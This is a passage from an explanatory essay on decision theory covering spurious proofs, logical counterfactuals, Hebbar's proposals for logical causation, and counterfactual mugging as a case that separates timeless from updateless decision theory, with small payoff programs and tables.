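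The algorithm that goes through outcomes from best to worst has a similar safeguard. Suppose PA proved that this agent never takes action *a*. PA would then also prove that *a* leads to the best outcome on the list, because anything follows from a falsehood. The agent would therefore take *a*, contradicting the proof, unless he had already found another action that leads to the best outcome, in which case he has lost nothing. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, the action that the agent provably avoided looked worthless to him.

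That safeguard protects the agent only when he is reasoning about himself. Soares and Fallenstein use the algorithm to find the best action for a program that always returns "Low". In principle, the program could return "High", "Med" or "Low", worth 3, 2 and 1 respectively. PA proves that it never returns "Med", and hence that if it returns "Med", the payoff is 3. If the algorithm checks "Med" before "High", it therefore recommends "Med". They question whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program chose differently, since it is hardly more of an agent than a rock with "Low" written on it. But a driver can sensibly ask whether a refuser would have been better off as a payer, and the algorithm can't reliably answer her question.

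Another repair is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that no option has zero probability. This keeps the conditional probabilities defined, but they may misrepresent what would follow if the agent chose an option deliberately. Suppose a hitchhiker always decides to refuse to pay, but a random twitch makes him pay one time in a hundred. If the driver can read his decision but cannot foresee the twitch, she leaves him in the desert whether or not he would have twitched. He would conclude from his accidental payments that willingness to pay does not get a hitchhiker a ride. Conditional probabilities mislead the evidential agent in Soares's cosmic-ray example in much the same way.

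Leong applies his method of erasure here by having the agent forget what kind of agent he is. An agent who knows that he always maximizes his winnings can consistently take only the $10, so he has no other choice to compare it with. If he forgets this, he can imagine himself as any agent who takes the $5 with probability *p* and the $10 otherwise. Such an agent wins 10 − 5*p* dollars on average, which is highest when *p* is zero. In Leong's view, playing chicken is a trick that lets an agent act as though he had forgotten without forgetting. Forgetting works well with the two bills, where it is obvious what each agent would receive. With the driver, one also has to decide which facts about her prediction to forget, and that depends on what would follow from a different output.

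### Why shorter proofs are not a reliable guide

If a false statement implies everything, perhaps its real consequences are the ones that are easiest to prove. Scott Garrabrant proposed an informal conjecture along these lines. If PA proves that X implies Y, and either does not prove that X implies the opposite or needs a much longer proof to do so, then Y is what would happen if X were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a small universe to argue against this:

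```python
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if PA is consistent:
            return 10
        return 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

Action 2 always pays $5. Action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe it is, so most people would say that an agent who took action 1 would get $10, but PA proves that the agent would get nothing.

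Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and does not get $0. PA must then be consistent, or the universe would have paid $0. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA must prove that action 1 leads to $10. PA also proves that the search succeeds, and hence that the agent takes action 1 and gets $10. So PA is consistent and proves both suppositions, which means that adding them to PA gives a theory that proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can do that. The suppositions therefore contradict PA, so PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets $0".

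PA does not prove the opposite, because it can't prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed and the universe would pay $0. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get $0 and arithmetic would be inconsistent. The agent actually finds no proof, takes action 2 and gets $5.

Limiting the search doesn't help. If the agent looks only at proofs up to length *n*, the misleading proof that action 1 leads to $0 is still short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of *n*. With this limit, PA can also prove that action 1 leads to $10, by running the agent to the end and finding that it takes action 2. But that proof has to be longer than *n*, or the agent would have found it.

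The post traces the error to the step from "the agent takes action 1" to "its search succeeded". This step is logically valid, but it goes backwards from effect to cause, because the search causes the action. Graph surgery prevents this by cutting the arrows into the action. The post concludes that logic does not yet have a good equivalent of that cut. The diagnosis is convincing, although it relies on the reader sharing the intuition that the agent would have got $10.

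Troll Bridge has a similar structure. A troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses it and the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent can prove that if it crosses, the bridge will be destroyed, so it doesn't cross, even though the bridge is safe. In the discussion under *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, its author accepts that agents that play chicken have trouble with this case.

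### An agent who seems to control every "No"

Spurious proofs can also make an agent think he controls things unrelated to him. Suppose somebody asks him for a favour and he answers "No". Across the street is a machine that prints "No" whatever anyone asks it. PA can prove what his program returns and what the machine prints, so it can prove that the two are equal. He can then conclude that if he had answered "Yes", the machine would have printed "Yes" too. The same argument applies to any other "No", such as one on a printed form. But PA also proves that the machine prints "No" whatever he says, so the implications give him no reason to prefer one conclusion to the other.

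This mistake could be expensive. Say ten acquaintances each owe him $200 and have refused to repay it, and a stranger asks him for a gift of $1,000. If he thinks his answer controls theirs, he expects that saying "Yes" will get him the $2,000 he is owed and leave him $1,000 ahead. So he gives the stranger the money, but the acquaintances still don't repay him.

FDT is supposed to distinguish the machine from a real twin. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the agent's correlation with his twin isn't spurious, because both run the same algorithm. But this requires a way to tell when two things run the same algorithm. The machine that prints "No" would qualify if agreeing on a single input were enough, but the driver would not if agreement on every input were required, since she works from an imperfect impression of the hitchhiker's mind.

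It is also costly to miss a dependence that exists. Soares and Fallenstein consider a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent who does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The agent gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if only the opponent cooperates and 0 if only the agent does:

$$\text{Cooperate: } 0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 0 = 1.6$$

$$\text{Defect: } 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$$

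An agent who sees the connection cooperates, while one who misses it thinks defecting is better by 1, whatever the chance that the opponent cooperates. To get this right, the agent needs a graph in which the opponent's move depends partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance. Soares and Fallenstein point out that drawing such a graph is harder than finding exact copies of the algorithm. They also ask how to treat algorithms that correlate with the agent's but never refer to it, and they have no general answer.

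### Three ways to derive logical causation

Hebbar, in *Operationalizing FDT*, thinks that some logical facts cause others, and that the direction matters. In Newcomb's Problem, the fact that an algorithm takes one box causes the fact that the predictor fills the opaque box, not the reverse. He hopes to infer these causal directions from patterns of conditional independence, as people often do with ordinary causes. Two facts are conditionally independent given a third if someone who already knows the third learns nothing more about either one from the other. For example, the screens of two calculators working on the same sum are independent given the answer.

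The hitchhiker's case shows how such patterns can show which way an arrow points. If, before working out his decision, he learns only that the driver will misread him, he learns nothing about whether he will pay. If he also knows that she has predicted payment, he can infer that he will refuse. When two facts are unrelated until one learns a third, both usually have arrows into the third. So the pattern suggests that arrows run from his output and her misreading to her prediction, and that none runs from her prediction to his output.

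This proposal requires a world model that assigns probabilities to logical facts, including facts about the agent's own program. It also requires the agent not to know those facts already, because a fact with probability 1 is independent of everything. Hebbar says the agent would need a way to forget a logical fact or return to a time before it knew the fact, and that a reasonable world model might not have one. The approach also assumes that the patterns determine which way the arrows point, but different graphs can fit the same probabilities and imply different results for an intervention. Hebbar expects this to matter little in practice, because the real world has so many variables that some pattern will usually reveal the direction.

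His next proposal uses a logical inductor as the world model, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. This gives the agent a natural way to forget, which is to go back to the probabilities from an earlier step. That step has to be early enough that the inductor has not yet settled what the hitchhiker's program returns, but late enough that its probabilities reflect how the driver's prediction depends on that output. There may be no such step. A commenter on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* raises a related worry about agents who rely on beliefs from before they did any logical reasoning. An agent has to reason to see how a program's code is connected to its behaviour, so there are no grounds for trusting what those early beliefs imply about the connection.

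Hebbar's third idea avoids forgetting altogether. It borrows from a measure of how much two strings of symbols have in common:

$$I(X : Y) = K(X) + K(Y) - K(X, Y)$$

Here *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces a string, or both strings together. If *X* and *Y* share structure, the shortest program that produces both is shorter than the two separate programs combined, and *I* is positive. Hebbar applies the same idea to proofs. Suppose it takes 1,000 lines to prove what the hitchhiker's program returns and 1,050 to prove what the driver predicts, but only 1,060 to prove both, because the driver's reasoning repeats the hitchhiker's. The proofs share 990 lines, so the facts are connected. A proof of what the "No" machine prints would share almost nothing with a proof of the agent's answer, so this measure should not give the agent control over the machine.

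People are often confident of things they cannot prove, so Hebbar would replace proofs with heuristic arguments, which give good reasons to believe a statement without proving it. The proposal then assumes that such arguments have a definite length and that the shortest can be found. The measure is also symmetric, so the direction of the graph's arrows still has to come from patterns among several facts. A commenter objected that the measure captures only positive dependence. One fact can make another less probable, but having a proof of one statement never makes another harder to prove. Hebbar wants to check whether the resulting graphs match his intuitions about what causes what.

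All three proposals are sketches. In Hebbar's best attempt at a full procedure, the agent writes down an intuitive guess at the graph, then revises it until the patterns of independence fit. He says a proper formalization would do without the guess.

### Counterfactuals as a tool of the undecided

There may be nothing here to formalize. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, only what the agent does and observes. While the agent is deciding, it does not know what it will do, so several actions are possible as far as it can tell. It works out what each would imply and picks the one with the best guaranteed result. Once it has chosen and knows its own code, every implication about the rejected options becomes trivially true, but it no longer needs those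 implications. On this view, proof-based UDT is roughly the right approach.

This view fits the way people deliberate and requires no impossible worlds, but it makes the value of an option depend on what the person evaluating it knows. For a hitchhiker who hasn't made up his mind, "if I pay, I get the ride" is informative. A driver who has already run his program and seen "refuse" can derive anything from the supposition that he pays. The essay was written by someone who had held this view but came to think that it makes it too hard for one agent to judge another's choices.

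The five-and-ten problem also remains, because an agent may become certain of his action before he takes it. One commenter would therefore replace implications with conditional probabilities, treating these as basic instead of defining them by the usual division. The agent can then have a definite opinion about what happens if he takes the $10, even while he is certain that he won't. The commenter claims that such an agent could avoid trouble in both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. Even if that is right, something still has to determine those probabilities. For the hitchhiker, this means deciding how likely the ride is if he pays.

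In reply to another of the commenter's suggestions, the essay's author said that a conditional is still not a counterfactual. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is plainly true, since somebody shot Kennedy, but "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is much less clearly true. A causal theorist would add that a choice depends on the counterfactual.

The author now prefers the essay's other proposal, that an agent's source code depends on his policy. On this proposal, a proof about the agent's actual code no longer implies anything absurd about the bill he leaves behind, so the agent doesn't need to play chicken.

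The commenter doubted that this would lead to good decisions. In the commenter's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which always pays $10, and going right, which always pays $5. To consider going right, the agent has to imagine that he has unusual code, and the most plausible world containing such an agent may be very different from his own. If one in ten of those worlds were extremely rich, he would soon come across one that made going right look attractive, and he might keep going right in a world where it always pays $5. The author replied that it is even stranger to imagine code that is known to maximize winnings picking the smaller sum. The commenter then found the idea more plausible, but still expected it to run into the same problem.

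## Why counterfactual mugging separates the timeless and updateless theories

Two agents could agree on all the consequences of each output and still choose differently, because one has updated on a fact and the other has not. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) lead to different choices for this reason. Parfit's Hitchhiker does not show the difference, since an agent can pay the driver under either theory.

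Omega, a predictor that never errs or lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives him $10,000, but only if he would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent first hears of the game when Omega appears, tells him that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money. Omega will never come back, so the agent gains nothing from a reputation for paying. Nesov also makes the coin deterministic, so the agent can't reason that copies of him elsewhere in a quantum multiverse are collecting $10,000.

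Before the toss, the two policies have these expected values:

$$\text{Pay: } 0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950 \qquad\qquad \text{Refuse: } 0$$

Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing.

Dai used this case as his first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, with heads and tails the other way round. With Nesov's labels, his program looks like this:

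```python
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails":
        if S("tails") == "pay":
            balance -= 100
    if coin == "heads":
        if omega_predict(S, "tails") == "pay":
            balance += 10000
    return balance
```

| Output of S on "tails" | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

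An updateless agent who receives the input "tails" still gives each run of the program a weight of one half. The agent can't ignore the run with heads, because Omega's prediction in that run depends on what S returns for "tails". The expected value of paying is $4,950 higher than that of refusing, so the agent pays.

This works even if Omega is an imperfect predictor, since Dai requires only that an output of "pay" make Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment. With these sums, an increase of more than one percentage point is enough, so an Omega with 51 per cent accuracy for both payers and refusers would be accurate enough.

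### The coin does not depend on the output

In the timeless diagram for Parfit's Hitchhiker, every arrow leads back to Output, so the hitchhiker's arrival in town lies downstream of it. The diagram for counterfactual mugging has a second starting point, the coin:

$$\text{Output} \to \text{Prediction} \to \text{Reward} \to \text{Outcome}$$

$$\text{Output} \to \text{Payment} \to \text{Outcome}$$

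$$\text{Coin} \to \text{Reward} \qquad\qquad \text{Coin} \to \text{Payment}$$

The agent gets no reward on tails, whatever Omega predicted, and makes no payment on heads, whatever it would have done on tails. The graph has no arrow from Output to Coin.

The timeless hitchhiker pays because, when he supposes that he refuses, he recomputes whether he reached town and concludes that he would still be in the desert. A timeless agent who faces Omega can recompute everything downstream of his decision in the same way and still refuse. When he supposes that his output is "pay", Omega's prediction changes to "pay", but the coin stays on tails. The prediction doesn't affect what he gets on tails, so paying just costs him $100.

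Hebbar's instruction to forget whatever lies downstream of the output makes no difference here either, because the coin isn't downstream. An agent who follows the equation of functional decision theory (FDT) does pay, because he sets the node for the input "tails" without conditioning on the coin and so still assigns heads a probability of one half.

If a timeless agent draws the diagram before the toss, he finds that the output "pay" has an expected value of $4,950. He would therefore commit to paying if he could, but would want to back out after seeing tails. A causal hitchhiker has the same problem with a commitment he makes in the desert. The timeless agent's diagram has a node for the coin but none for his knowledge of it. When he learns that the coin landed tails, he can only set the coin's node to tails, which removes the heads outcome from his calculation.

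In July 2009, Yudkowsky said he had no general theory under which an agent would pay Omega. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that causal and evidential agents refuse to pay and that a UDT agent pays, but it calls the timeless theory's answer undefined. It adds that if Omega kept returning, even a causal agent might pay to improve its chance of getting $10,000 in the next round.

This disagreement would remain even if somebody solved the problem of logical counterfactuals. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why an agent should have to suppose a mathematical falsehood about his own program. The agent could instead suppose that he is the kind of agent who pays, and such agents are possible. That may be a better supposition, but in making it he would still have to decide whether to hold fixed the fact that the coin landed tails.

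The two cases also differ in who benefits from paying. With a perfect driver, every payer survives and loses $1,000, while every refuser dies. If 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers each play Omega's game, about 500 of the payers win $10,000 and the other 500 lose $100, while the refusers win and lose nothing. The payers do far better on average. But among those who see tails, every payer is $100 worse off than every refuser, and whether an agent is a payer or a refuser has no effect on how the coin lands.

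### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

Omega could use a mathematical fact instead of a coin. If the trillionth decimal digit of pi is even, Omega asks for $100. If the digit is odd, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent who would have paid had it been even. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this kind of problem counterlogical mugging. An agent who has not calculated the digit has no reason to favour even over odd, so he values the policy of paying at $4,950, as with the coin. Omega then proves to him that the digit is even and asks for the $100.

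Dai's original theory does not settle whether the agent should pay when a digit replaces the coin. With the coin, the weights on the two runs are part of the agent's preferences, and no input can change them. With the digit, there is only one world program, which calculates the digit and then asks for money or gives it, so the choice depends on the agent's mathematical intuition subroutine. If the subroutine is weak, it assigns even odds and the agent pays. If it is good enough to calculate the digit, the agent expects to lose $100 by paying and nothing by refusing, so it refuses even though it has never updated on any input.

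To make him pay, his designer has to add logical updatelessness. Such an agent chooses a policy using the probabilities he assigned to mathematical statements at an earlier stage of his reasoning, even if he has since proved or refuted them. According to *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Vladimir Slepnev argued for the essential idea in 2012, and Paul Christiano and others proposed an algorithm based on it, UDT 1.5, at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in 2013.

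Paying is harder to defend here than it was with the coin, which could have landed heads. The digit could not have been odd, so Omega would have paid the $10,000 only in a logically impossible world. A policy of paying still looks sensible to someone who expects many such bets. If Omega used a thousand different digits, about half would be odd, and an agent who always paid would gain nearly $5 million in the actual world. That argument does not apply if there is only one bet and the agent already knows the digit.

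### How much an agent should disregard

An agent who disregarded all the mathematics he knew could not work out that the bet was worth taking. Let *e* be his probability that the digit is even, and let *d* be how much an output of "pay" raises the chance that Omega predicts payment. Paying is better than refusing by

$$10{,}000\,(1-e)\,d - 100\,e$$

If he uses everything he knows, *e* is 1 and paying loses $100, so he refuses. If he reasons from a stage where he had worked out almost nothing, *e* is one half, but he may not yet see that Omega's calculation is connected to his own. Then *d* may be below 0.01, and he refuses again. To pay, he has to reason from a stage where he knew about the connection but not the digit, although both are mathematical facts. There may be no such stage, since the digit may have been easier to calculate than Omega's program was to understand.

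*Two Types of Updatelessness* describes the same predicament. The agent should be updateless enough to give Omega the money, but still know enough about the problem's structure to avoid acting randomly. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers a similar test, asking how a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that receives no results, would handle the bet on a digit. Working on this question made the author less confident that an agent could be fully, rather than partly, updateless.

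The question also arises for ordinary facts. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose that the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise plays Omega's game. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better while *p* is below about 33 per cent. (Another commenter put the limit at 9/29, or 31 per cent, after entering the fee as $1,000.)

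An agent who initially gave No-mega a 40 per cent chance, and who never updates, will refuse to pay Omega even after seeing that it isn't No-mega. One commenter thought it obviously wrong to keep using the old odds at that point. Because UDT does keep using them, it recommends paying only if the agent's earlier beliefs favoured doing so, and it does not specify those beliefs. Nesov's description doesn't specify them either, because nobody had considered such beings before Omega appeared.

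In 2023, Martín Soto and Abram Demski were trying to formalize logical updatelessness using logical inductors. Soto described the work in a comment on Dai's post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* and linked to a rough report. They had built the obvious algorithms and run into several known problems, including commitment races. In a commitment race, each side gains by committing before learning what the other will do, so both may rush to make incompatible demands.

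They had hoped to combine two benefits. An agent who learns a fact before choosing his policy can choose a better one, but choosing first prevents others from exploiting what he is about to learn. Soto later concluded that, by definition, no agent can have both benefits for the same fact, because a fact learned after the policy is chosen cannot have guided the choice.

Yudkowsky objected in a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that updateless agents are not afraid of information. He argued that they are the ones who can learn safely, because learning doesn't stop them from coordinating with their counterfactual selves. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can let its actions depend on what it learns, as the agent who listens to the weather forecast does. But the agent's earlier beliefs determine when it will do so, and those beliefs may have been poor.

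*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a compromise for agents who have failed to think of some possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of something new, he revises his earlier beliefs and reconsiders his commitments accordingly. If he had never thought of No-mega, he would add it and recalculate. But he would not drop heads from the calculation after seeing tails, because he knew all along that the coin might land either way. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* motivates this kind of approach by arguing that UDT works well in well-defined problems that the agent's earlier beliefs made likely, but that in some senses an agent who follows it does not learn. It isn't obvious how the compromise should treat a proof about a digit of pi, since the result may be new to the agent even though his old beliefs already implied it.

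### Keeping the $100

Someone who refuses to pay after seeing tails can point out that paying benefits no one who exists. Nesov accepts this and asks whether paying can still count as winning. One commenter answers that if Omega had instead announced, "I would have given you $10,000, but you would have refused to pay," the agent would wish he were the sort of person who pays. To be that sort of person, he has to pay when the coin lands tails. Another replies that the coin has already been tossed and the agent has lost. The wish gives him a good reason to become a payer before the toss, but a causal theorist would say the same of the hitchhiker in the desert and still deny that he should pay once he reaches town.

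A third commenter offered a more familiar case. A lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out when the seller calls, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would probably pay Bob back. But you will go on living next door to him and may want more such favours. Bob would presumably also have given you the winnings without first predicting whether you would cover a loss. So a person can consistently repay Bob and refuse Omega.

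The refuser's best defence is that he cares about heads before the toss because it may turn out to be his own future, and stops caring once he sees tails. Dai calls such values indexical because they refer to "me", "here" or "now". They are not reflectively consistent, since someone who has them will want to prevent his later self from acting on them. UDT avoids this problem because its utility function is defined over whole histories of the world, without reference to "the branch I am in". This assumes that the agent has no indexical values, but Dai observes that humans seem to have them.

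A symmetric version of the bet makes refusing harder to defend. However the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if he would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who pays either way is certain to finish $9,900 ahead, while one who cares only about the side he sees is certain to keep his $100 and get nothing more. The payer can therefore show that he does better without averaging over a world that never happened. The refuser can reply that he is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a counterfactual version of himself, where each player's payment benefits only the other. He might even pay for selfish reasons if he is sure that he would act the same way on both sides, though he would have less reason to assume this if Omega asked for $200 on tails and $100 on heads.

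In *Understanding Trust*, Demski considers a theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different theory. TDT has this defect if the agent expects to meet Omega, because he would do better to switch to a theory that recommends paying. The argument has force for anyone designing an agent who will face such bets, but an agent who meets Omega without warning and refuses to pay never had the chance to switch.

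### Reasons for paying

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) discusses what could persuade someone who is not already updateless to act as though he were. One reason is that he has committed in advance to do whatever he would have wanted to bind himself to, had he known about the problem. This commitment comes too late if he makes it after learning that the coin landed tails, and it may come too late if Omega has already made its prediction. If the prediction came first, a causal agent's commitment would not cover the bet, because it could not have caused the prediction, but an evidential agent's could, because making it is evidence of what Omega predicted.

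The agent might also care about what happens in worlds he knows are not his own. A timeless or evidential agent with such preferences will pay without any earlier commitment, because his output on tails is linked to what he receives on heads. A causal agent with the same preferences won't pay, because paying has no effect in the heads world. To pay in the version that uses a digit of pi, the agent would have to care about impossible worlds, which the post calls nonsensical. There may be a possible world where Omega bet on the opposite parity, but Omega might always choose its digits by a fixed rule that allows no such world.

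Omega might make its prediction by simulating the agent, who then can't be sure that he is the real one. If he is the simulation and pays, the real agent gets $10,000. If he cares only about the real agent's money, paying is worthwhile whenever his probability of being the simulation is above about 1 per cent. This argument works even for a causal agent, but Omega would be lying when it told the simulated agent that the real coin had landed tails. Omega might also simulate someone who reasons exactly as the agent does but has different aims and doesn't want to enrich him. The agent would also have to judge how likely he is to be one observer rather than another, and how to do this is disputed in the field called anthropics.

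The hitchhiker needs less than this. The table applies these reasons to his case, to the coin, and to a digit of pi that the agent has known from the start:

| Reason for paying | Hitchhiker in town | Coin landed tails | Digit known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing whatever depends on the output | Enough, if he forgets all that his arrival taught him | No help | No help |
| Earlier commitment | Enough, if made in time | Enough, if made in time | No help |
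| Caring about worlds that the evidence rules out | Enough for timeless and evidential agents | Enough for timeless and evidential agents | Only if he cares about impossible worlds |
| Possibly being a simulation | Only if the driver simulates him | Enough, if Omega may simulate him | Unclear |

The remaining reason to adopt UDT is that every rival seems worse. According to the post, this argument gets most of its force from the trouble other theories have with anthropics. Some combinations of a decision theory and a theory of anthropics lead an agent to accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. UDT avoids anthropic reasoning, but it leaves open which earlier beliefs to use and how much mathematics to disregard.

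Dai himself wrote in his 2023 post that he was "really not sure" whether UDT was even on the right track. UDT had first looked like a clear advance because it seemed to deal with anthropics, counterfactual mugging, Newcomb's Problem and cooperation between identical reasoners all at once. But it also raised problems that few people had considered, and as far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the ones he listed.

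In one case, a few causal agents are hidden in a large population of UDT agents, and random pairs play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The UDT agents cooperate, since their opponents probably reason as they do, and the causal agents defect. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein used, a causal agent usually gets 3 and a UDT agent usually gets 2. A commenter thought this was no worse than the advantage any cheat has when everyone trusts them. Dai also asked how humans, who cannot read their own source code, could work out which other agents' decisions are linked to theirs.

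Dai was no more satisfied with FDT. In a comment on the post about the four motivations, he said he had declined to co-author the FDT paper because the theory relies on logical counterfactuals. He suspected that ordinary conditionals might be enough. Another researcher told him that later work on learning agents supported the intuition behind UDT, even if none of the old formal versions was right. Dai replied that promising approaches to philosophical problems often turn out to have new problems, and that he was reluctant to give up much of his suspicion that UDT had been a wrong turn.
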